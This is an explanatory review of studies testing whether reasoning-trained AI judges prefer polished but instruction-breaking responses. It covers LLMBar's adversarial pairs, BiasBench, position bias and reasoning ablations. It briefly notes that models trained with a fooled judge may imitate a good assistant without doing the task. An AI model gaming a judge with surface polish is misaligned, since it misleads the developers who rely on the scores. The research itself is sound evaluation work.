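# Whether reasoning-trained AI judges resist polished responses that break instructions

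## What a reasoning judge is and how the test pairs are built

An AI judge is a language model that reads an instruction and one or more responses to it, then scores the responses or picks the better one. Developers use judges because human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" and found that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Developers now use judges to rank chatbots, pick the best of several drafts and supply the reward signal for training new models.

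Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* that judges often prefer a polished response that does not do what the instruction asked (an off-instruction response) to one that does (the compliant response). Polish means the surface qualities that make a response read better: length, warmth, formatting and concrete detail. The paper also warns that developers who rely on such judges may end up with models that imitate a good assistant without doing the task. Using a stronger model as the judge does not automatically fix this. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, a 2026 test of twelve biases, found even Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly susceptible to several of them.

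Developers have begun to use reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, as judges. Some have also trained models specifically to reason about verdicts. It is not obvious that either step makes a judge less likely to favor a polished response that breaks instructions.

### Scoring one response, comparing two

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two basic formats. A pairwise judge takes an instruction x and two responses a and b, writes reasoning t, and returns a verdict y: (x, a, b) → (t, y). A pointwise judge takes x and a single response a, writes reasoning t, and returns a score s: (x, a) → (t, s). To compare two responses with a pointwise judge, one scores each separately and picks the response with the higher score.

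The problem with scoring responses separately is that they often tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values, and two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When asked to compare the two directly, the same model nearly always picked one.

Comparing two responses directly may itself bias a judge. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Comparative Trap* that it amplifies a judge's bias toward verbosity and an authoritative tone, because surface differences are the easiest to see when two texts are compared. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) likewise found that distracting features flipped pairwise preferences more often than they flipped scores. However, Zeng and colleagues tried both formats with GPT-4 on pairs in which one response was more polished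 and the other followed the instructions, and found no significant difference. The format probably matters only for some judges. Most research on polish has judges compare pairs.

### Why both orders count

A pairwise judge reads one response before the other, and the order can change its verdict. Zheng and colleagues had judges compare two similar answers from the same model to each question, then swapped the order and had them judge again. GPT-4's verdicts were consistent 65% of the time, and those of Anthropic's early Claude-v1 only 24%. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that three newer small models gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap in 25% to 76% of cases.

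Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured position bias in 21 judges as the distance between 0.5 and the share of wins that went to the response in first position. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, whose wins split roughly 69 to 31 between the two positions. Reasoning models were generally less biased, but GPT-5.4 still scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. A low score on one task doesn't rule out bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a modest 0.041 on chatbot answers, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong bias towards the second response when the same model judged summaries.

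Researchers run each pair in both orders, as (x, a, b) and (x, b, a), because repeating the same order would not reveal a judge that always picks the first response. They combine the two verdicts in different ways. Zheng and colleagues declare a winner only if both orders agree. Zeng and colleagues report average accuracy over the two orders and the positional agreement rate, which is the share of pairs where the judge picks the same response in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues use a stricter measure on some benchmarks, position-consistent accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only when both verdicts are right.

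Average accuracy, agreement and position-consistent accuracy are easy to confuse. Let c be the share of pairs a judge gets right in both orders, and f the share on which its verdict flips when the order is swapped. Exactly one of the two verdicts on a flipped pair is right, so average accuracy is c + f/2. Agreement is 1 − f, and position-consistent accuracy is c. A judge with 80% average accuracy and 90% agreement is right in both orders on 75% of pairs. A judge that always picks the first response has 50% average accuracy, 0% agreement and 0% position-consistent accuracy.

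The order of the responses matters most when a judge rates them about equally. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that order significantly affected GPT-4's verdicts when its scores for the two responses were within about a point. A judge that credits one response for following instructions and the other for polish may well score them this closely, so testing in only one order would give especially noisy results on these pairs.

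### Four kinds of judge

Judges also differ in what they write before the verdict, and in whether anyone trained them to judge.

A verdict-only judge writes nothing except its choice. The prompt that Zeng and colleagues used for it forbids any explanation and allows only two possible answers. Their short chain-of-thought judge is the same model with a different output format: a brief explanation first, and the winner only at the end. The sequence is deliberate. A language model generates text from left to right, so reasons that follow a verdict cannot have influenced it. (Reasons that precede it may not have either.)

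A general reasoning model prompted to judge writes far more, and it learnt to do so on other tasks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, point out that current open models of this type learn to reason from problems with checkable answers and are not explicitly optimised for judging. They measured whether the skill carries over to judging, using Qwen3 models that can run with reasoning on or off. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, instead compared reasoning models with non-reasoning siblings, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

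An RL-trained judge has been trained with reinforcement learning on the task of judging. For example, researchers at Meta built J1 by starting from ordinary Llama models and rewarding them when the final verdict matched the label. This signal is called an outcome reward because it ignores the reasons for the verdict. The resulting reasoning need not be very long, as most of the smaller pairwise J1 models settled at around 500 tokens, or a few hundred words.

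Reasoning judges include general reasoning models and RL-trained judges, since both reason at length before giving a verdict. A finding about one kind may not hold for the other.

### The construction of LLMBar

A test of resistance to polish needs pairs in which the more polished response breaks the instructions and there is little doubt about which response complies. Ordinary preference data meets both requirements poorly. Human annotators agreed with one another on only 63% of comparisons in MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers, where chance would give 50%. The more polished responses in such data also tend to be the better ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between response length and verdict on MT-Bench for any of their 21 judges. That is reassuring about everyday comparisons, but it is little evidence of how the judges would handle pairs in which the longer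 response ignores the task.

Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar to fill this gap. It has 419 pairs, each with an instruction, two responses and a label for the better one. Of these, 100 form the Natural set, which they took from existing preference data and heavily pruned and rewrote. They discarded one pair whose instruction was to write a single yes-or-no question. Both responses did so, one with a question about lunch and the other with a question about a meeting, so the label reflected only personal taste.

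The other 319 pairs are adversarial, meaning that the off-instruction response tends to look better. They fall into four subsets.

Neighbor is the largest set, with 134 pairs. The researchers take an instruction I from a dataset and search the same dataset for the most similar instruction I′ whose similarity to I is below a cut-off, so that the two still differ enough. They measure similarity as the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. A weak model, a LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, answers I. A stronger source answers I′. Depending on the dataset, this is ChatGPT, OpenAI's earlier text-davinci-003 or a human writer. The researchers then pair both answers as responses to I, so the better-written one answers the wrong instruction.

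One such instruction asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. Its neighbour asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube. The stronger model's response explains the method and gives the formula 6s², but doesn't calculate an area. The weak model answered 144, which the researchers corrected to 96.

For the 92 GPTInst pairs, GPT-4 wrote the neighbouring instruction and ChatGPT answered it. GPT-4 often made only a small substitution, such as turning a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" into one about "bigger fish to fry". The 47 GPTOut pairs have no second instruction. Instead, the researchers gave GPT-4 the original one and asked for a response that looks right but is useless. Most of its responses were either correct or plainly bad, which probably explains why there are so few pairs. The researchers wrote the 46 Manual pairs themselves. In one, the question is what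 happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The compliant response says there was an independence referendum, while the other describes the region's culture, economy and politics without mentioning the vote.

The researchers then filtered the candidate pairs. Four ChatGPT-based judges read each pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts, and the researchers discarded the pair if a majority were right. On every remaining pair, those judges were therefore right at most half the time. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's low scores on this set are partly due to this filtering. They also note that GPT-4 may have an unfair advantage on GPTOut because it wrote the misleading responses. The filter also selects for pairs that fooled a 2023 judge, and a current judge may make different mistakes.

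Finally, the researchers checked every remaining pair by hand and corrected or dropped the faulty ones. To test the labels, they drew 80 pairs at random and gave each to two of the paper's authors who had not curated the set. The two agreed on 94% of the pairs (18 of 20 Natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial ones). That is far above the usual level for preference data, but most of the remaining errors of a judge scoring in the mid-90s may be on pairs with debatable labels. For example, one GPTOut instruction reads "Make up a nickname for me." The response labelled better asks the user for an interesting fact, and the other proposes "Nickname". The proposal is useless, but a reader could fairly object that the preferred response doesn't make up a nickname either.

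LLMBar remains in use, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) lists it among its test sets for judges. But some judges may now score well on it partly because they trained on similar pairs. For everyday prompts, the losing responses in J1's training data come from a model that answered a "noisy" variant of the instruction, which is nearly how LLMBar's Neighbor and GPTInst pairs were built.

### Find, detect, weigh

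In an invented test pair, the instruction is to write a two-sentence notice telling residents that the lift will be out of service on Tuesday. One response reads: "The lift will be out of service on Tuesday. Please use the stairs." The other reads: "Dear residents, we are sorry to say that the lift will be out of service on Tuesday while engineers replace a worn cable. We know how many of you rely on it. If the stairs are difficult for you, ring the office and a porter will help with shopping or prams. Thank you for your patience!"

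Many residents would prefer the longer notice. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) defines a faithful judge as one that bases its verdict on the intrinsic qualities of the responses, such as correctness and clarity, rather than on extraneous cues. That definition does not settle this case, because the offer of a porter is also an intrinsic quality. To be faithful to the instruction, a judge must also put compliance first, which is the standard used for LLMBar's labels.

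The judge must do three things. It has to **find** the constraint, meaning a requirement that anyone can check, which here is the limit of two sentences. It has to **detect** the breach by comparing both responses with the limit and noticing that the longer one has four sentences. And it has to **weigh** the breach correctly, so that it counts for more than the apology, the explanation and the porter.

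Finding the flaw is easy in this example, but not always. In one Manual pair, the task is to give a concrete plan for a school science project, and the more polished response describes how to build a time machine. The instruction doesn't include a requirement that the project be physically possible.

Failure at any of the three steps leads to the same wrong verdict, so the verdict alone does not show which step failed. A right verdict does not prove that all three succeeded either, because a judge that simply prefers short texts would get the lift notice right without counting sentences.

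### Two rival predictions

On one view, reasoning lets a judge check responses more thoroughly. A verdict-only judge has to find the requirement, detect any breach and weigh it without writing anything down. A reasoning judge can copy out the requirement and count the sentences in each response. Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 learnt to list criteria, write a reference answer and re-examine whether the responses were correct. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models with reasoning switched on were more accurate and more consistent across a range of bias tests. If this view is right, long reasoning should help most where a breach is hard to find.

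The opposing view, called the advocacy prediction here, is that reasoning gives a judge more arguments for the impressive answer. A judge can praise the longer lift notice for its tone, its explanation and its mention of the porter, but can say little for the short one except that it follows the instructions. Zeng and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023, when the reasoning of their short chain-of-thought judges often leaned further towards superficial quality. Zhang and colleagues describe cases in which reasoning led judges to weigh irrelevant considerations, which made their verdicts worse. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning judges often work through a set of metrics and can then give a response too much credit for length or concreteness.

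The advocacy prediction has two versions, which would produce different results. In the first, the model's arguments change its verdict, so a model that picks the compliant response without reasoning sometimes picks the polished one when it reasons, and accuracy falls. In the second, known as rationalization, the model already prefers one response and its reasoning only defends that preference, so accuracy may not change. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses "rationalization bias" for the systematic production of persuasive rationales (a judge's stated reasons for its verdict) that cite features which did not cause the decision.

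The same judge can also do both checking and advocacy. Long reasoning might make it better at finding and detecting breaches but worse at weighing them, because a breach it has noticed becomes one entry in a list of merits and faults. Overall accuracy would then show only the net effect, which could be close to zero. Pairs with an obvious breach come closer to testing weighing alone, and pairs with two equally plain responses come closer to testing detection alone.

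## The same model judging with and without long reasoning

In the earliest test of reasoning on LLMBar, GPT-4 judged the adversarial pairs less accurately when it wrote a short explanation before its verdict. Zeng and colleagues gave it the same few general rules in both conditions, such as to check first whether a response honestly carries out the instruction. It scored 80.8% when it gave only a verdict and 76.6% when it explained first. Accuracy fell on all four adversarial subsets, and most on the Manual pairs, from 80.4% to 73.9%. On the Natural set, it fell only slightly, from 95.5% to 94.5%.

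The explanations also made GPT-4 more sensitive to the order of the responses, with agreement between the two orders falling from 91.0% to 87.6%. These figures imply that GPT-4 was wrong in both orders on 14.7% of the adversarial pairs without an explanation and on 17.2% with one. So about 2.5 of the 4.2 lost points came from consistently preferring the wrong response, and the rest came from verdicts that flipped with the order. When GPT-4 explained its choice in both orders and then reconciled any conflicting explanations, its score rose back to 80.1%.

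This result comes from one 2023 model that wrote a few sentences of reasoning and was not trained to reason at length. But it shows that writing reasons before judging can make a judge worse on this kind of pair.

### Four pairs of models, two benchmarks

Huang and colleagues compared four reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of misleading response pairs, LLMBar's adversarial set and BiasBench. In each BiasBench pair, the worse response exploits a known bias in judges, such as a preference for longer responses.

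| Non-reasoning model → reasoning model | LLMBar (%) | BiasBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 76.49 → 79.00 | 81.25 → 65.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 67.71 → 79.31 | 82.50 → 67.50 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct → Thinking | 59.25 → 83.07 | 81.25 → 77.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B Instruct → Thinking | 64.55 → 77.55 | 80.00 → 75.00 |

The reasoning model did better on LLMBar and worse on BiasBench in every pair. The size of its advantage on LLMBar depended mostly on the non-reasoning model's score, since the non-reasoning models ranged from 59% to 76% while the reasoning models all scored between 77% and 83%. Three of the four reasoning models still scored below the 80.8% that GPT-4 reached in 2023, when it was given rules and judged without explaining its choice. That comparison is rough because GPT-4 had the help of the rules and had written some of the misleading responses.

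Huang and colleagues attribute the split to the kind of fault in the losing response. In their account, a reasoning judge notices when a response clearly fails to follow the instruction, as in LLMBar, but overrates a response that does well on generic metrics such as length or concreteness. If so, both predictions from the previous section would be right, each for a different kind of pair. But the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the table suggests.

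BiasBench has only 80 hand-crafted pairs, according to *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), so the fall from 81.25% to 77.50% is three pairs and the fall from 80% to 75% is four. Even if no pair moved the other way, three changed verdicts would all go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time, and four would do so an eighth of the time. R1 lost 13 pairs and QwQ-32B lost 12, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

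On LLMBar, the DeepSeek gain is the uncertain one. R1 judged only 8 more of the 319 response pairs correctly than V3 did, whereas QwQ-32B gained 37 and the Qwen3-30B reasoning model gained 76. The DeepSeek comparison is therefore good evidence that long reasoning does harm but weak evidence that it helps, and the reverse is true of the two Qwen3 comparisons. Only the comparison between Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B clearly shows both effects.

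### Which BiasBench pairs break the instruction?

Huang and colleagues also give scores by category for the DeepSeek pair and for Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. Converted from percentages into numbers of correct verdicts, they are:

| BiasBench category | Pairs | V3 | R1 | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Concreteness | 14 | 13 | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Continuation | 12 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
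| Empty reference | 13 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Knowledge | 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Nested instruction | 12 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

The names "length" and "concreteness" describe what makes the worse response attractive, but not what is wrong with it, which could be a broken instruction or a false statement. The other names describe the situation or the fault. Going by those names, the losing response fails to follow the user's instructions in both nested-instruction pairs, where it would obey a request embedded in the supplied text, and continuation pairs, where it would continue the text when the user asked for something else.

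The knowledge category is a borderline case. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the user asks what is meant by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The wrong response explains the idiom "breaking the ice", which means nearly the opposite. They argue that a judge that picks this response has misunderstood the sentence, and that such mistakes should not count as bias. Reasoning made no difference in this category, where all four models got 7 of 12.

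Only 14 of the 25 losses are in the first two rows, where length or concreteness can mislead the judge, so reasoning also hurt elsewhere. R1 lost its other five pairs in the continuation category, where it scored below half. QwQ-32B lost three pairs in continuation, two in nested instruction and one in empty reference. Closer reading of the instruction should have improved results in these categories.

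Results also differ across LLMBar's four adversarial subsets. Every pair in them contains an off-instruction response, yet R1 did worse than V3 on the largest subset, Neighbor, judging 94 of 134 pairs correctly against V3's 102. R1's gains on GPTInst (83 of 92, against 74) and Manual (37 of 46, against 29) offset this loss. QwQ-32B improved on all four subsets, but least on Neighbor.

The way the researchers built these subsets may explain the results. A judge that copies out the instruction and compares it with each response is likely to spot the small substitution in a typical GPTInst pair. In a Neighbor pair, the off-instruction response is usually better written, so a judge can notice the mismatch and still decide that this response is more useful. If so, long reasoning helps judges detect a breach but not decide how much it should count. That would also fit the continuation losses, though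 the evidence is limited to two model pairs and a few dozen verdicts.

Huang and colleagues also collected pairs in which one response is better overall but the other is better on a single dimension, such as helpfulness. They asked each judge which response was better overall, then which was better on that dimension alone. Among the pairs where the judge had first picked the better response overall, they counted how often it switched to the other response. The reasoning model switched more often in all four comparisons. For example, R1 switched 95.2% of the time and V3 87.8%, while Qwen3-Next switched 91.2% of the time with reasoning and 82.5% without it.

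Reasoning judges can therefore put one criterion above the others when the prompt names it. Their trouble on BiasBench may come from choosing the criteria themselves. PlanJudge, a method from the same paper, has the judge work from an evaluation plan. With the best version of PlanJudge, R1 and QwQ-32B both score higher on BiasBench than their non-reasoning counterparts do without it.

### How closely the pairs match

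Huang and colleagues paired models from the same base model or series, which is much better than comparing, say, a DeepSeek model with one from OpenAI. But developers trained the two models in each pair differently after the shared stage, and that training may have changed which answers they prefer, what they know and how they judge, as well as how long they reason.

R1 scored lower than V3 on JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard factual and logical comparisons (80.48% against 84.19%), although reasoning raised scores by 3 to 19 points in the other three pairs. The authors attribute R1's lower score to its training method, which they think makes it more prone to invent facts. If R1's training can explain its lower score on JudgeBench, it can also explain some of its 16-point drop on BiasBench, the largest drop in the table.

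The non-reasoning models may also have reasoned briefly before judging. For the single-dimension test, the judging prompts printed in the paper ask every model for a short explanation before the verdict, so that test, at least, compares short reasoning with long reasoning.

### One set of weights, reasoning on and off

A cleaner method is to switch reasoning on and off in a single model, so that the weights, the learned numbers that define the model, stay the same.

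*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested three small Qwen3 models with and without reasoning on RewardBench, a large collection of labelled pairs. It used the same prompt in both modes and presented every pair in both orders. RewardBench's Chat Hard category is the important one here because most of its pairs come from LLMBar. Reasoning raised accuracy on Chat Hard from 60.1% to 78.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 46.6% to 60.1% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The 0.6-billion-parameter model went from 44.5% to 46.6%, which is still worse than guessing.

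The paper also breaks down the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts on Chat Hard. Both modes were right 56.3% of the time and both were wrong 17.3% of the time. The reasoning mode alone was right in 22.5% of cases, and the non-reasoning mode alone in 4.0%. Reasoning therefore corrected more than half of the mistakes the model made without it, and made about one in fifteen of its correct verdicts wrong. Some of those changes are due to chance, because the model samples its words and would not give identical verdicts if run twice.

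This is the best evidence that reasoning itself, and not some other difference between models, helps with LLMBar-style pairs. One version of the advocacy prediction is that arguments lead the judge to abandon a correct verdict. That can have happened in at most roughly 4% of these cases, while more than five times as many improved.

The result may not carry over to stronger judges. The gains shrink as the starting point rises:

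| Judge | Accuracy without long reasoning (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 59.3 | +23.8 |
| Qwen3 4B (Chat Hard) | 60.1 | +18.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64.6 | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.7 | +11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT-4 (short explanation) | 80.8 | −4.2 |

This is partly because a judge that starts with a low score has more room to improve. The Chat Hard pairs also differ slightly from LLMBar's adversarial set, and GPT-4 wrote only a short explanation. The two smallest Qwen3 models don't fit the trend. They started below 50% but gained less than the 4-billion-parameter model, presumably because they couldn't reason well enough to improve more. Still, we would expect this pattern if reasoning mostly adds checks that a strong model already makes without writing them down.

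Zhang and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. They looked at the pairs that a model judged differently with and without reasoning, where choosing the right mode could improve the verdict. Larger models had less to gain from this choice because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

They also found that the benefit depends heavily on the subject. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, where a judge can check a calculation or trace what a program does. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports a similar pattern for the 4-billion-parameter model. Reasoning raised its score by 19 points on RewardBench's maths and coding category, 3.5 points on safety, and 1 point on ordinary chat, where it already scored 95%.

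It isn't clear which of these subjects an off-instruction response most resembles. Counting the sentences in the lift notice is a small verification task, like checking a sum, but deciding whether an offer of a porter makes up for two extra sentences is not. Zhang and colleagues say that reasoning helps when a verdict needs explicit verification and adds little when surface cues already reveal the better response. Those cues tend to mislead in LLMBar's adversarial pairs, so the finding that reasoning adds little doesn't apply to them.

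### Sentences added to the pair, and polish added to the response

Several studies report that reasoning judges are less biased, which seems to contradict the BiasBench results. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers altered the response pairs.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* ran six bias tests on Qwen3 4B. Four added a sentence to the prompt saying that 90% of people preferred one response, that a named chatbot or a human expert had written it, that its author belonged to some demographic group, or that its author volunteered at an animal shelter. A fifth swapped the order of the responses. Averaged over RewardBench's categories, the reasoning mode gave more consistent verdicts in every test. But a claim about an animal shelter has nothing to do with the quality of an answer, so a reasoning judge can ignore it, while a warm tone or a helpful extra detail may be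 a real merit that the judge has to weigh.

In the sixth test, which is closer to the question of polish, the researchers took pairs whose correct label can be verified and had another model lengthen the losing response. On Chat Hard, Qwen3 4B scored 59.5% for consistency without reasoning and 71.9% with it. So reasoning reduced this model's bias toward longer responses, but much of the bias remained.

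Zhou and colleagues took pairs of responses that people had labelled and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both, adding a surface quality to the worse response and removing it from the better one. The seven surface qualities were length, citations of authorities, attractive formatting, confidence, flattery, cheerful tone and concreteness. Five more tests covered position, majority opinion, gender, race and a phrase that imitates second thoughts. They measured the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the change.

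The paper concludes that strong reasoning helps reduce bias. Overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (10.2%), DeepSeek-R1 (11.8%) and OpenAI's o4-mini (12.3%) did much better than GPT-3.5 (35.2%) or Qwen2.5-7B (26.9%). But the last two are also older or smaller models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

Results for Kimi-K2-Instruct, a large model that doesn't produce long reasoning, cast doubt on the conclusion. Its overall figure was 12.4%, about level with R1 and o4-mini, but this was mostly due to position and majority opinion. Polish affected it less. Lengthening the worse response overturned 13.0% of its correct verdicts, against 22.5% for R1 and 30.5% for o4-mini. For concrete detail, the figures were 1.4%, 10.0% and 5.6% respectively. Kimi was more robust than R1 on six of the seven surface qualities. This isn't a matched comparison either,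 but it agrees with the BiasBench finding that R1 is particularly swayed by length and concrete detail.

The way Zhou and colleagues filtered their pairs may also make reasoning judges look better. To check that the rewriting had not reversed the true order of quality, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself a reasoning model, judge the rewritten pairs, and kept only those where its verdict still matched the human label. This removed any pair that Gemini misjudged because of the added polish, and those are the pairs that other reasoning models are most likely to misjudge.

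Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, studied the same DeepSeek pair as Huang and colleagues but took a more pessimistic view. One test falsely claimed that most people preferred the wrong response. The paper concludes that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to such claims, but R1 lost less accuracy than V3. On four sets of human preferences, R1's accuracy fell by 36, 17, 16 and 13 points, from starting scores of between 63% and 74%, while V3's fell by 45, 36, 30 and 19 points. Long reasoning wasn't necessary to resist the claims, since GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, lost between 4 and 11 points.

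R1 was also less sensitive than V3 to the order of the responses. On the set with the largest effect, R1 was right 60% of the time when the better response came first and 85% when it came second. V3's figures were 39% and 93%. Wang and colleagues suspected that these models read the later response as the conclusion of a train of thought. When they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses, both R1 and V3 chose the second more often.

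Two studies compared DeepSeek's R1 and V3 as judges and found opposite results. R1 resisted a false claim about majority opinion better than V3 did, but it did far worse than V3 on BiasBench, where the misleading feature is in the response. The versions of the models may differ slightly between the studies, but that could hardly explain such a reversal. Reasoning can help a judge discard a cue that it recognises as irrelevant and still leave it more impressed by length and detail. Tests that add a sentence to the prompt are therefore poor evidence of how judges treat polished responses that break instructions, whatever their results.

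R1 was steadier on factual multiple-choice questions, which Wang and colleagues also tested. The false majority claim lowered its accuracy by 10 points in maths and 2 in history and psychology, but its accuracy in chemistry rose by 5. A judge that can work out the answer can check the majority's claim against it. A judge might also be able to check an off-instruction response in this way when the breach is easy to verify, such as a missed word limit.

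### More reasoning, and less

If a judge uses long reasoning to find arguments for the more impressive response, it should do worse when it reasons for longer. To test this, researchers have to set the amount of reasoning themselves. They can't just compare a judge's long chains of reasoning with its short ones, because harder pairs of responses tend to lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

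*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as a judge at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. The paper's test suite, SAGE, has no labels and instead measures how often a judge contradicts itself when comparing six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. The answers come from six models of very different ability in the easy version, and from a single model and close in quality in the hard version. The judge was more consistent at higher reasoning settings, though the paper describes the improvement as minor.

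The same researchers also tested their judges without the detailed explanation they normally wrote before the verdict, using a prompt that allowed only the verdict. On the easy version, most judges became less consistent. On the hard version, the effect depended on the judge's ability. Qwen3-30B became about 52% less consistent, while a few of the strongest models, including DeepSeek-V3, stayed as consistent or improved. As with the shrinking gains on LLMBar, the explanation matters most to judges that are weak without it.

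However, SAGE can't show whether those judges chose correctly, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would never contradict itself and would get a perfect score. Among the thirteen judges the researchers compared, those that contradicted themselves more on the easy version also made more mistakes on LLMBar's adversarial set (a rank correlation of 0.80). Consistency is therefore a fair guide to which judges are good in general. But a change that makes one judge more consistent may not make it better at rejecting polished responses that break instructions, and it could strengthen some judges' preference for polish.

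SAGE's results by question type are less encouraging for instruction-following than its overall figures. On the hard version, DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself on 39.6% of pairs overall and DeepSeek-V3 on 46.7%. The gap was much wider in maths (27.6% against 49.0%), but there was almost none on questions that test precise instruction-following (45.1% against 45.5%). On the easy version, R1 contradicted itself less often than V3 on those instruction-following questions (14.2% against 18.5%). So reasoning may help when one response follows the instruction much better than the other and do little when they are close.

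### The shorter response is usually right

Another reason for caution about the LLMBar gains is that a judge could improve just by favoring long responses less, without getting better at noticing broken instructions. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), a study of judges' internal activations, reports that always choosing the shorter response gives 79.9% accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial set. This rule ignores the instruction, yet it does better than three of the four reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested.

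A simple model shows how little this would take. Suppose that a judge looks only at length and picks the shorter response with probability p. Its accuracy is then

0.799p + 0.201(1 − p) = 0.201 + 0.598p.

For a judge that looks only at length, each 10-point rise in how often it picks the shorter response adds about 6 points of accuracy. R1's 2.5-point advantage over V3 would need a rise of only 4 points, and QwQ-32B's 11.6-point advantage would need about 19. Of the four scores, only the Qwen3-30B reasoning model's 83.1% is higher than such a judge could reach, and only by 3 points. Real judges look at more than length, so these figures only show how large the confound could be.

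A weaker bias toward long responses probably doesn't explain R1's and QwQ-32B's gains on LLMBar, because both models did worse than their siblings in BiasBench's length category. R1 got 10 of 17 pairs right against V3's 15, and QwQ-32B got 9 against 12. This is only a partial check, and the numbers are small. QwQ-32B's 37 extra pairs probably do reflect closer attention to the instruction.

The confound is harder to dismiss for the Qwen3 models. They had the largest gains on LLMBar and the smallest losses on BiasBench, as would be expected if reasoning weakened their preference for longer responses. In the lengthening test, reasoning made Qwen3 4B harder to sway with a longer response. Its 19-point gain on Chat Hard could come from better checking, a weaker preference for length, or both.

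Pairs in which the compliant response is longer would help distinguish a judge that checks instructions from one that has merely learned to distrust length. For example, the instructions for the lift notice could require the date, the reason for the closure and a number to call, and the shorter response could be two smooth sentences that leave out the number. A judge that merely distrusted length would wrongly prefer the shorter response.

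## Checking constraints one by one

The gains on LLMBar don't show whether reasoning makes judges better at finding a requirement or at detecting when a response breaks it. Researchers can separate these steps by giving the judge a list of the constraints and asking whether the response meets each one. If they also compute the score themselves by adding up the judge's answers, any mistakes come from detection rather than from finding or weighing the constraints.

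Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, tested judges with such a list and without one, on responses that differ little in polish.

### Pairs that differ in compliance and little else

IF-RewardBench has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. 393 are single messages, 202 come at the end of a longer conversation, and 247 come with a system prompt, which is text a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. For each instruction, one model wrote eight responses, which keeps style and writing quality fairly similar. Scripts checked some constraints. For the rest, two people labelled whether each response followed each constraint, and a third checked samples and settled disagreements.

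The researchers then decided which pairs to rank. Let j(y, k) be 1 if response y follows constraint k, and 0 if it doesn't. Response v counts as better than response u only if

j(v, k) ≥ j(u, k) for every constraint k, and j(v, k) > j(u, k) for at least one.

The benchmark doesn't rank two responses if one keeps to the word limit but omits a required topic and the other does the reverse, so nobody has to weigh one breach against another. Annotators also removed pairs in which the responses differed a lot in style, format or writing quality, and pairs in which the less compliant response was better written. About 71% of the pairs remained, some 9,100.

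This is almost the reverse of LLMBar's adversarial design, and it also removes the length confound. The better response is the longer one in 49.35% of the pairs, so always choosing the shorter response would be right only about half the time, compared with 79.9% on LLMBar's adversarial set. The drawback is that IF-RewardBench can't be used to test whether a judge that has detected a breach will penalize a more attractive response for it.

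With the checklist, a judge marks each constraint as followed or not, and the response's score is the share of constraints marked as followed. Without it, the judge compares two responses at a time under a prompt that puts instruction-following first. The researchers turn its verdicts on all the pairs into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

They score the resulting rankings with Kendall correlation. It takes the number of pairs that the judge puts in the right order, subtracts the number in the wrong order, and divides by the total. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one about 0 and a reversed one −1. If there are no ties, a judge that orders a share p of the pairs correctly scores 2p − 1. (The version used here adjusts for ties, which are common when scores come from five or so yes-or-no answers, so conversions back to p are approximate.)

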